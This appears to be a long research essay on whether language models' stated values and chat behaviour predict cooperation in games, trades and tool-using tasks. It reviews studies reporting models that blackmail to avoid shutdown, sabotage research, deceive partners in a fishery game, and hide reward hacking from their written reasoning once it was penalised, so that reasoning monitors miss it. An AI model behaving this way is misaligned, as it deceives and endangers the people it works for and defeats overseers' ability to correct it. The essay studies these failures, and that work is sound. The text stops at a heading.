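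These results call for some caution. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest models, matched the human direction in 82% of cases, and the team tested no models that reason before answering. The results for single models also come from repeated runs of the same model, whose self-ratings vary little, so a real link would have been hard to detect. And giving in to a user isn't the same as cooperating, so a model that calls itself agreeable but keeps its view of a moral dilemma may be behaving as the company wants.

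People's accounts of their values don't match their choices very well either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 scenarios from Reddit posts asking for advice, and offered actions that each expressed one of ten values, such as benevolence or security. They compared how often each respondent chose a value with how highly they rated it on a questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.32 for ten language models and 0.41 for 47 people. A weak match is therefore not a particular sign that a model is insincere, but it still makes the questionnaire a poor guide to the model's choices.

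In the scenarios, the ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Their questionnaire profiles differed more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile correlated with the others at only 0.70 on average, a difference that hardly appeared in its choices. Rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for the scenarios. But choosing an action in a Reddit scenario still means answering a multiple-choice question, and the answer has no consequences for the model.

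*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites another comparison, by Gu and colleagues, that found a substantial gap between models' stated preferences and their choices. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask about preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a value from every pair, its stated ranking correlated at only about 0.2 with the ranking its choices implied. When the researchers let it answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values and discarded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

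Forcing a model to choose apparently produces many preferences that it doesn't hold firmly. Every model gave a neutral answer to at least 48% of the value comparisons when it could, and the remaining preferences predicted choices better, especially in more capable models. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too pushed many correlations to around zero or below, because some models then made too few definite choices for their rankings to mean much. The company might therefore learn more from the few values its model still prefers when it can answer neutrally than from a complete ranking.

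Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which explicit values influenced the decisions of agents that use websites, but the agents were still highly sensitive to what was prominent on the page. A model that sincerely ranks respect for colleagues first might still delete a colleague's booking if the calendar program presents deletion as the obvious next step.

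### Promises made before a move

A promise is more specific than a questionnaire answer, and a researcher can easily check whether the model kept it because the move follows immediately. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool. The pool grew by 60% and was split equally, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed.

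In groups made up of copies of one model, agents contributed something in 59% of turns without public messages and 92% with them, averaged over six models. Grok 3's share rose from 4.5% to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed every time even without messages, but it gave 20 tokens instead of 10 when they were allowed. The messages evidently changed what the models did, as well as announcing what they would do. If the company tests its model only in games with a chat before each move, it may overestimate how well the model cooperates without one.

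Most models usually kept their promises. The researchers counted a promise as broken when the contribution missed the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. Qwen Plus broke promises most often, failing to keep 13.3% of 143 explicit ones. When only public messages were available, the researchers flagged 33.5% of its promises, including vaguer ones. Grok 3 contributed little when left to itself, but its deception rate was only 0.9%. Keeping promises and cooperating are evidently separate habits, so a company that wants both has to measure each separately.

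Promise-keeping also depended on the rules of the game. When an agent acting as manager could punish others, Qwen Plus contributed in 56% to 76% of turns, up from none in the basic game, but it still made false promises. When punishment was anonymous, deception increased in most of the models, including GPT-4o, where it rose from zero to 2.4% of cases.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Across nine models and six single-round games, the models departed from a public announcement in 56.6% of situations on average. But the models hadn't made these announcements themselves. To give every model the same temptations, the researchers told it what it had supposedly announced, along with the other players' announcements, and then let it choose in private.

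The 56.6% also includes departures that nobody would mind. In one game, players decide how many fish to take from a lake that collapses if they take too many. A player who announces a catch of five but takes three to save the lake has broken its word, but for the group's benefit. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The second figure is the better estimate of how often the models betrayed others.

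Seyedin and colleagues found far fewer breaches of promises that models made themselves, which casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' argument that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. However, Seyedin and colleagues used repeated games, which give players a reason to stay trustworthy. Assistants also often inherit promises, a situation close to the one Shi and colleagues tested. For example, if a conversation last week ended with an agreement to let another team have a room on Friday, the model handling the calendar today may know of it only from a note.

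### Reasoning written before an action

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of bad intentions. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. The lowest score meant that the reasoning never mentioned the promise, while higher scores required explicit mention of lying, betrayal or the fact that nobody could see the move. For most models, the majority of broken promises scored low. These models seem to have chosen the most rewarding move without considering the promise at all, though the scores can't reflect reasoning they didn't write down. Either way, a monitor looking for a plan to deceive would miss most of the broken promises.

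Training can also remove evidence of a behaviour from a model's reasoning without stopping the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an RL run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

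The model discussed shortcuts less without behaving better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. Together, the two measures imply that unmentioned shortcuts became roughly four times as frequent. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about level in a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small, was not part of any released model, and did not involve cooperative dialogue, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. If a grader marks a model down whenever its reasoning considers breaking an agreement, the model can improve its score by leaving that part out.

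Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even without such a penalty, the reasoning may not reflect what produced the action, so researchers at Anthropic say they treat it cautiously. If the reasoning included a plan to delete a booking and hide the deletion, that would be strong evidence that the model isn't cooperative. Kind words about the other team would be much weaker evidence that it is, especially if the training examples contained similar remarks.

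### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

A model can also give different accounts of itself depending on whom the question seems to be about. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They then asked the same open-ended questions in two forms, one about what Claude thinks and the other about what "you" think, and the answers differed. The difference remained when later chat training included high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and it was also present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

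The team thinks the model had learned facts about a character called Claude but did not fully identify as that character, so it didn't always answer as Claude. The name a scenario gives the AI can also affect its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario called it by another name. If the company names its assistant and asks what that assistant would do about a booking, a considerate answer may show only that the model has learned the assistant's description. Asking what "you" would do is a useful check, though a model can also learn a standard answer to that question.

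### When a self-report is informative

The same project provides the best evidence that a model's account can predict its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on different mixtures and amounts of constitution documents, then gave them a small amount of general chat and tool-use training. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values, and they blackmailed less often in a test where blackmail could prevent their shutdown. The researchers describe the correlation as high but give no coefficient. They conclude that the models had internalised the constitution to some extent rather than merely memorising it.

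This is more persuasive than a questionnaire score because the documents weren't about blackmail, and a model couldn't pass the blackmail test simply by reciting the constitution. But the models were trained on different amounts of material, and more training could have improved recall and conduct independently. Recall would then predict conduct only because both reflect the amount of training. Kutasov and colleagues also report that RL improved recall without improving the answers to open-ended questions. A company that relied on recall as its measure during RL could therefore see progress when its model's stated values had not improved.

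A self-report is most useful when nobody has trained the model to give it. The company could remove every passage where the assistant describes its own character from its 10,000 conversations, and avoid rewarding such descriptions later. This would remove the most direct way for training to improve the self-reports without improving conduct. Training would still influence them, since a model trained on considerate replies will probably describe itself as considerate.

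A model's account of itself should also predict its conduct, measured separately. Suppose the company trains eight versions of its model on equal amounts of different conversations, asks each how it would treat another team's booking, and then counts how many bookings each deletes when given control of the calendar. If the versions that express more reluctance also delete fewer bookings, the company has some reason to use the question as a quick check on a ninth version trained in a similar way. It would need to repeat the comparison after further training, because a model can come out of that training still endorsing a charter in chat but no longer following it when it acts.

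## Whether cooperation carries over to games with other agents

Researchers can measure conduct separately from a model's account of itself by counting deleted bookings, but they more often use games because every move leaves a clear record. An assistant gives up nothing by answering considerately in conversation, but in a game, the model and another player each choose an action, and fixed rules determine their payoffs. If a model sends the other team a warm message and then defects, researchers can score the message and the move separately. They can also raise the payoff for defecting without changing the story, or rewrite the story and keep the payoffs.

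However, a model can't spend points as a person spends wages, and they affect its choice only if it has been prompted or previously trained to collect them. When a study reports that a model gave up points to cooperate, it's worth checking whose points the model was instructed to maximise.

How far the game is from the training examples also matters. Suppose a model has learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma about climate funds. The easiest test of transfer keeps the payoffs and changes the story, perhaps to tariffs. A harder test changes the payoffs or the available choices, for example by letting players contribute any amount to a common pool. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports on 12,000 pairs of players in games with different payoff scales, a difference that standard game theory treats as irrelevant. The scale still affected how often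 models cooperated, and the effect varied with the model and the language of the prompt.

The hardest test moves the model to a new kind of environment, such as a simulated world where agents wander around and barter, and no option resembles the "cooperate" of the training examples. Every game is this far from the training of the company's model, because its 10,000 conversations contain no games. If it defected in a points table, the result would be weak evidence of how it treats colleagues. But if it cooperated more than its parent there, the result would be better evidence of a broad disposition than the same result from a model trained on the game.

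### Training on the dilemma itself

Hsing and colleagues trained their model on the Red-Black Game and then tested it at all three distances. The game is a team version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each team 3 points and betraying a cooperator earns 6. Each team has five agents. In every round, they take turns recommending a move and giving reasons, then decide by majority vote. The discussion is deleted before the next round, so the agents remember only the result.

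The training examples came from five stories, including climate funding and vaccine sharing. The researchers held back three others for testing: a bare points version, a trade war, and two engineering teams sharing a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). They trained Qwen3-14B because it had cooperated worst of the seven models they tried. In the test stories, groups of five unmodified copies cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one copy with a trained one raised this to 62.2%, and groups of five trained copies reached 95.6%.

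Not all fine-tuning has this effect. The researchers trained another copy with the same settings on 10,607 examples of general reasoning, and a team of five such agents cooperated only 31% of the time. The original method also worked on a different model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, where one trained copy raised cooperation among its unmodified teammates from 62.7% to 97.0%. So the content of the examples changed how the agents voted, which a change of style alone can't explain.

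It's less clear that the agents were making a sacrifice. In the GPU story, each team gets 1,000 tokens per second if both request the standard amount of memory. If one team grabs more, it gets 1,500 and the other gets nothing. If both grab more, they get 800 between them. But the agents' instructions are to maximise both teams' throughput, "because we're shipping one product together". Requesting the standard amount gives a higher total whatever the other team does. The total is 2,000 instead of 1,500 if the other team also requests the standard amount, and 1,500 instead of 800 if it grabs more. In the trade-war prompt, the goal is likewise the highest welfare of both nations combined, though the instructions also include a warning not to be the sucker at the table. In the points version, the goal is "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS", with no indication of whose points count.

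In two of the three test stories, a model could cooperate just by following its instructions carefully. The unmodified copies had the same instructions and usually didn't cooperate, so training changed something. It may have made the agents willing to lose points for the other team's sake, or taught them to take a request for the best total literally. Telling each team in the GPU story to maximise its own throughput would help distinguish these two explanations.

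According to the paper, the opponent in the main experiments defects in every round. A team that cooperates 95.6% of the time against such an opponent gives it points in nearly every round with no prospect of any in return, which is hard to explain as strategic cooperation for the team's own benefit. But it is what one would expect from the training data, because Kimi-K2 wrote the examples under instructions to keep cooperating even after being exploited and to end every example with a vote to cooperate.

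Training can also produce agents that are harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained with Advantage Alignment, a reinforcement learning method. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they earned nearly the full cooperative payoff against copies of themselves and against a player that always cooperates, but they defected against one that always defects. Cooperating selectively is also the profitable policy in a repeated game, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would return a favour from a partner they'd never meet again.

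### Voting without arguing

A trained agent casts one of its team's five votes, so when it raises the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%, most of the extra cooperative votes must come from its teammates. Hsing and colleagues tested how much this depended on the agent's arguments by letting it vote as usual but limiting what it said to a bare recommendation such as "I vote BLACK" (black is the cooperative choice). Cooperation fell to 38%. Taken at face value, this means about two thirds of the improvement came from the agent's arguments and a third from its vote and bare recommendation.

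Three or four trained agents in a team of five can win every vote by themselves, yet when they weren't allowed to argue, cooperation was only 50%. The scores suggest that this figure averages a team that always cooperated with an opposing team that never did. If the opponents defected in every round here too, each round in which the trained agents' team also defected would have lowered the two teams' combined score by at least 6 points, while each round in which it cooperated would have left that score unchanged. The combined score was zero, so the team must have cooperated almost every time. If the trained agents had instead often voted to defect once they could no longer argue, that would have been evidence against a cooperative disposition. If the 50% is an average of both teams, it isn't comparable with the 89% and 98% for teams whose trained agents could argue. The 38% for a single trained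 agent may be the same kind of average, in which case we can't tell from it how much the arguments mattered.

A model can also be good at persuading others to cooperate without being cooperative itself. The researchers repeated their procedure with arguments for defecting, and put one agent trained on these into a group of unmodified LLaMA agents. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. They also replaced the three trained cooperators in a team with unmodified agents, so that the team had no trained agents left. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%. The agents could see the record of earlier rounds, and a history of successful cooperation was apparently enough to sustain most of the cooperation, especially in the pandemic and AI safety stories.

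A group's cooperation rate is a poor measure of any one member's disposition. A better measure would be how often each trained agent votes to cooperate when the vote is private and there is no discussion beforehand. The team of five trained agents comes closest to this, but each agent could still hear the others' arguments.

Talking also helps players who are already willing to cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) summarizes human experiments as showing that communication works by letting people agree on a plan, commit themselves with promises and renegotiate after a breakdown. Two games in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) show how much renegotiation can matter. In one, two silent agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to probe the other's strategy. They then copied each other's previous moves out of step, one returning to cooperation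 just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 they had settled into mutual defection. In the other game, which allowed messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, talked, and went back to cooperating in round 18. These are only two games, but the silent pair probably failed as much from poor coordination as from unwillingness to cooperate.

More communication does not always increase cooperation. In public goods games run by Seyedin and colleagues, groups that could send only private messages contributed in 70% of turns on average, compared with 92% when messages were public. Gemini contributed in only 31.5% of turns with private messages, compared with 55.5% when no messages were allowed. Private messages allowed side deals that other players could not check. A company that tests its model only in open group discussions could easily miss this effect.

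### From voting to trading

The strongest evidence that the training changed more than behaviour in the Red-Black Game comes from Sugarscape, a simulated world with 100 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Agents need both sugar and spice to live, but half use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so most need to trade. When two agents meet, they chat and negotiate, and each decides whether to hand over what it promised. Hsing and colleagues gave every agent the same exploiter prompt, which described naive people as opportunities and trust as a liability. One population used the trained model and the other used the unmodified model, and neither had practised trading.

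The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents. They were also more likely to live to old age instead of starving (85% compared with 13%), and were about three times as wealthy when they died. These differences appeared in an environment that looks nothing like the training examples. Hsing and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave the agents a disposition that reshapes their beliefs as they interact.

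But in Sugarscape, selfish agents also benefit from trade. The exploiter prompt tells agents to accumulate as much as they can and to trade whenever this increases their holdings. An intelligent egoist with plenty of sugar and four days' supply of spice would look for a partner and offer terms the partner would accept. The trained agents ended up richer as well as more cooperative, so they may have followed the selfish instructions more competently than the unmodified agents did. The success rate also doesn't separate betrayals, in which one side breaks its word, from trades that fail because the two sides can't agree on a price.

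The evidence that the agents' beliefs changed is weak. Each agent has an identity score from −1, for pure self-interest, to 1, for pure altruism, which it adjusts by up to 0.1 after an encounter depending on how fair the encounter seemed. All started at −0.8. The trained agents' scores rose by 0.046 on average and the unmodified agents' by 0.002, so after a lifetime of trading the trained agents still rated themselves at about −0.75. In another Sugarscape experiment by the same team, a single completed trade moved the score by about 0.07. The rise could also have come from successful trades, whatever made them succeed. The score is also a self-report, which can be inaccurate.

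In a further experiment, the researchers mixed trained agents given altruistic prompts with unmodified agents given neutral prompts. Encounters between the two kinds led to a trade 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for encounters between two neutral agents. Trained agents can apparently trade well without trained partners. But the altruistic prompt could also explain the higher trade rate, because it includes instructions to offer favourable terms and even to accept bad deals to save someone who is starving.

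A learned style can't explain these results. A habit learned in the Red-Black Game could explain the votes, but it could explain the Sugarscape results only if it extended to any discussion that ends in a deal. Strategic cooperation fits the Sugarscape results well but fits poorly with votes that keep rewarding a team of defectors. A cooperative disposition fits both, but so does the possibility that the model learned to vote for cooperation in group dilemmas and separately became better at reaching agreements. One could test between these two explanations with trades in which the partner has already handed over its goods, the two will never meet again, and nobody else will hear of the outcome. An agent with a cooperative disposition would usually still hand over what it owed.

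### How strategic reasoning transfers

Transfer to new games is sometimes taken as a sign that a model has learned something like a value. But a model that has only learned to think about its long-term interests can show the same transfer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, studied games that could last 500 rounds and found that cooperation often declined when models could see more of the past. One old betrayal stays in view for many rounds and keeps provoking retaliation. (In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues report that ordinary assistant training tends to make this decline worse.)

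To test whether forward-looking reasoning would help, *Memory Curse* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from a public goods game. The training examples were chosen for their attention to long-term consequences, regardless of the final action, though 98% ended in cooperation. When the model could see 80 past rounds, the training raised its cooperation rate by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across four games, three of which it had not been trained on. The cooperative options had different labels in these games, so the model can't simply have memorised which label to choose.

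The prompts, however, told the models to maximise their own long-term rewards and gave a 99% chance that each round would be followed by another. Under those conditions, cooperating is usually in a selfish player's interest. Take the Red-Black payoffs without the bonus rounds, and suppose that a partner will cooperate until it is betrayed once and then defect for good. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, a player who always cooperates can expect

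$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

while one who defects from the start can expect

$$6 - 3\delta - 3\delta^2 - \dots = 6 - \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever $\delta$ is $1/3$ or more. At $\delta = 0.99$, cooperating is worth 300 points and defecting is worth −291. The trained Mistral model had learned to reason about such consequences, so it would likely apply the same reasoning in a new game. It might stop cooperating as soon as it read in the prompt that the next round was the last.

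### Separating trust from generosity

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may cooperate because it cares what happens to its partner or because it expects something in return. Economists separate these motives with two simpler games. In a trust game, the first player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) explains that if both players are purely selfish and play only once, the first will send nothing because it expects the second to keep everything. A dictator game is the same except that the second player can't return anything.

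Suppose the sender expects to get back $r$ dollars for every dollar it sends, and values a dollar in the other player's hands at $a$ times a dollar of its own. Sending one dollar costs it that dollar, brings back $r$ and leaves the other player with $3 - r$. In the trust game, the sender's gain from each dollar sent is therefore

$$(r - 1) + a(3 - r)$$

In the dictator game $r$ is zero, so the expression reduces to $3a - 1$. A selfish sender, for whom $a$ is zero, gives nothing in the dictator game but sends money in the trust game if it expects more than a dollar back for each dollar sent. A sender that expects nothing back but values the other player's dollar at more than a third of its own gives money in both games. The difference between the two expressions is $r(1 - a)$, so if a sender values its own dollar more than the other player's, the extra amount it sends in the trust game reflects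 the return it expects. Real players tend to send only part of their money, which the formula doesn't predict, but it does show the direction of each motive's effect.

Both people and models often combine generosity with the expectation of a return. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reports that people send more in the trust game than in the dictator game, and that GPT-4 does too, though its difference was only just statistically significant. Smaller models such as Llama2-13b showed no sign of taking the other player's possible return into account. A small model that sends the same amount in both games may therefore be generous, or it may fail to distinguish between them.

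The receiver's choice measures concern for the other player even more clearly, because a single game ends with that choice and self-interest can't explain returning anything. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, an agent fine-tuned on examples generated from moral preferences sent almost everything as the first player, at an average rate of 0.99, and reciprocated at a rate of 0.88 as the second. However, the examples came from a formula for choosing between payoffs, so the agent had been trained on much the same kind of decision.

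### Training on descriptions of other people

Kumar and colleagues used both games to study a different kind of transfer. They trained models on synthetic documents that described chatbot users and contained no games. Starting from 1,625 everyday situations, such as a researcher surveying a field, they generated four sets of about 12,000 documents each. The sets had the same tasks and settings and differed only in the main motive attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done. For instance, researchers in the prosocial set review a field to share its findings with their peers, while those in the antisocial set do it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. They trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

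The copies adopted the beliefs they had read about, according to their answers and measurements of their internal states. In the trust game, copies trained on prosocial documents (prosocial copies) sent more money to unfamiliar people and chatbot users than antisocial copies did. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the prosocial copies again sent more ($3.4 to an unfamiliar person, compared with $1.1 from the antisocial copies). But the prosocial OLMo copies expected to get less back if they sent the full $10, $12.6 compared with the $13.2 that the antisocial copies expected.

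The researchers then gave the Qwen copies a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges, showing either fair returns or almost none. In some games, a random device rather than the other player set how much came back. The device's record showed the same amounts, and the other player still received whatever wasn't returned.

| Who decides the return | Record | Sent by prosocial copies | Sent by antisocial copies |
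|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Fair | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Chatbot user | Fair | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device | Fair | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial copies sent $7.2 through the device, which passed most of it on to someone else, so neither caution with money nor a dislike of enriching others explains why they sent less to a person with the same bad record. They seem to have objected specifically to a person who could have returned the money and chose not to. OLMo's results support this only in part. Its antisocial copies also sent more through the device than to such a person, $3.5 compared with $1.5, but its prosocial copies sent even more through the device, $6.5.

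The prosocial copies sent nothing to a person who had exploited others in three recorded exchanges, but sent $4.3 when the record showed ten. It's hard to see why seven more examples of exploitation would make someone more trustworthy, so sending the money shouldn't be taken as good judgment, and a customer whose money was at stake would object to it.

When asked how much the chatbot user with a fair record would send back if they sent the full $10, the prosocial copies forecast $14.9 and the antisocial copies $15.2. Yet the prosocial copies sent about $8.6 and the antisocial copies only $3.7. Such a small difference in expectations can't explain a gap that large.

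Selfishness can't explain it either. If sending $10 brings back about $15, then $r$ is about 1.5, and a selfish player should send everything. Assuming the return is proportional to the amount sent, a copy that sends $8.60 can expect to finish with $14.30, and one that sends $3.70 can expect to finish with $11.85. By its own forecast, the antisocial copy was giving up about $2.45 by sending less. In the formula above, a sender with this forecast gains from every dollar it sends unless $a$ is below $-1/3$, which would mean it was willing to lose $1 to deprive the user of $3.

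The antisocial copies may have had such a grudge against chatbot users, but it's at least as likely that their forecasts had little effect on how much they sent. The researchers asked for the forecast in a separate prompt, so a copy had no written forecast to refer to when it decided how much to send. They also calculated the forecast as an average over five ranges of possible returns, so two copies could have the same average even if one was confident of getting $15 and the other thought it would get either a great deal or almost nothing. A cautious player in the second position would send less.

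The dictator game didn't settle the matter, because the antisocial copies' gifts to chatbot users varied widely between training runs. The antisocial copies sent an unfamiliar person with no record $3.47 in the trust game and $3.02 in the dictator game, so the chance of a return made little difference. The researchers regenerated the antisocial documents, trying to leave out descriptions of how AI assistants behave. Copies trained on the new set held the same bleak view of users, but sent $5.14 in the trust game and $9.39 in the dictator game. Under the formula, a player that expects any return gives more in the dictator game only if it values the other person's dollar above its own, which would be a strange result of reading about exploitation. The regenerated documents probably changed how the copies responded to the two prompts in a way that neither trust nor generosity describes.

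Even training on sad stories can change how much a model sends. Kumar and colleagues trained another copy on stories of bad luck that was nobody's fault, such as a frost that ruins an orchard. It predicted about the same return as the original model did, but sent only $2.5 on average, compared with $3.5. If the company's training conversations were unusually cheerful, its model might well send more in a trust game for reasons unrelated to keeping agreements.

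Users like the one who wants to credit Priya are mostly decent, so a model trained on thousands of those conversations might also come to expect decency from everyone. It would then cooperate more in games because it trusted its partners more, and might stop after a few of them failed to cooperate. To help detect this, the company could ask the model to predict its partner's move alongside each choice, and add a dictator game.

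### Sharing a lake

Kumar and colleagues also tested their models in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 that remain grow back to 100, so the agents can keep catching this amount for the full 12 months. Kumar and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own long-term income.

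Five copies of the original Qwen model reached month 12 in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one of them with an antisocial copy, none of 15 groups got that far, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial copy caught 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 each. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. In the months after it had promised a limit, it planned to exceed that limit 82% of the time. In one run, it chose a catch slightly over the agreed limit because the excess "can be easily explained away", and afterwards told the group that it hadn't meant to upset the balance.

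Overfishing was a poor strategy even for a selfish agent. The agent with the ready excuse took 30 tons in the first month, planned to take 12 in each of the next two, and took 15 in the fourth, when the lake collapsed. That comes to about 69 tons, whereas an agent that takes 10 tons a month for a year ends up with 120. A purely strategic player would therefore have kept to the agreement for most of the year, so the original model's good record in the fishery doesn't prove that it has a cooperative disposition. The final month would be more revealing, because there's no longer any reason to leave fish in the lake. But the researchers counted a group as having survived if more than 5 tons were left before the last catch, so emptying the lake in month 12, as one of the prosocial groups did, didn't count against it.

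Prosocial training brought no improvement. With one prosocial copy among four original ones, 14 of 15 groups survived. With five prosocial copies, only 6 of 15 did, although groups of the original model never failed. Training on documents had left some copies prone to answering in the style of an article or in the wrong format. The team gave all the Qwen models a short course of RL, which didn't completely fix this, so some of the failures may have come from these errors. The OLMo models had no such RL. The original OLMo model sustained the lake in three of five runs, while all 15 groups of prosocial copies collapsed. When a single prosocial copy joined original OLMo agents, 7 of 15 groups survived, compared with none when the copy was antisocial. In both models, it was much easier to destroy cooperation by describing people as exploitative than to create it by describing them as kind.

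For comparison, the researchers trained more Qwen copies on existing texts about misaligned AI systems and put one at a time into the lake with four original agents. Five of 15 groups survived. These copies never wrote down a plan to mislead anyone, and they described their own catch as fair, restrained or cooperative in 101 of 102 private decisions. But in 11 of the 15 runs, the copy took more than its sustainable share in the first month.

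## Whether good conduct in conversation carries over to tasks with tools

A player in one of these games knows that it has to make a choice, and usually knows whom the choice affects. A model that works with email and files often has to notice both things for itself while doing something else. Chat training can prepare a model poorly for such work, as Anthropic learned when it tested Claude 4, the family of models it released in 2025. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the training meant to make those models harmless consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But when the new models had tools and a strong motive to misbehave, they sometimes resorted to blackmail.

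The company is taking a similar risk. All of its 10,000 conversations take place in a chat window, and it now wants to let the model edit calendars.

### What models fall back on

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct with three honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, the model handles an organisation's email and has an assigned goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that a man who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him or let the wipe go ahead. The other two scenarios give it a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three.

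Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The harmlessness training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or other training, such as coding, might have encouraged it. The harmlessness training might also have left a gap, so that a model in an unfamiliar situation did whatever its pretraining made likely. They think the gap is the main cause. On this account, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in such stories tend to, a pattern it learned from science fiction.

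Researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. Although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail, the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. In another experiment, training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

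So a model's general expectations about AIs can change what it does with tools. That doesn't prove those expectations caused the original failures, because a good influence can offset a bad one that came from somewhere else. The researchers also point out that misconduct kept falling during RL, which is evidence against the idea that harmlessness training had rewarded it. But they ran that RL only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether training in coding or other skills played a part.

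If the gap explanation is right, the company's model may have no trained habit to follow when it finds another team's booking in a calendar file. It would then do what its pretraining makes likely for an assistant with a hurried user. It might still behave well, but the 10,000 conversations would have contributed little to that.

### Good examples and good reasons

One possible remedy is to train the model on situations like those in which it misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Because every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very much like the test, we would expect a larger drop even if the model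 had learned only a habit tied to that kind of situation.

One likely reason is that the model apparently wrote the replies itself. A model that behaves well in 78% of these cases already gives such replies a fairly high probability, so training on them changes little.

Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the behaviour, including blackmail in the same kind of scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the replies removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. Replies that all look harmless can evidently still pass on a tendency of the model that wrote them, although Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the text carry it. If another model wrote the company's 10,000 conversations, the company should test that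 model with tools too.

Kutasov and colleagues then kept the scenarios and improved the replies. They generated the new replies with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but it usually explained why. In one of the original replies, an AI that inspects damaged ships could sabotage a rival system. It writes at length about vessel safety and the rival's mistakes, and mentions briefly that it won't commit sabotage. In one of the improved replies, an AI that could alter performance data works through its duties not to deceive or falsify records, and looks for a legitimate way to raise its complaint.

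Training on the improved replies cut misconduct to about 3%. Limiting every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The reasons appeared in the replies themselves; the team had switched off the hidden reasoning trace for these datasets. If the same holds for cooperation, the company's model would learn more from an assistant that explains that Priya did the work and should decide who sees it than from one that silently adds her name to an email.

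### Advice to somebody else

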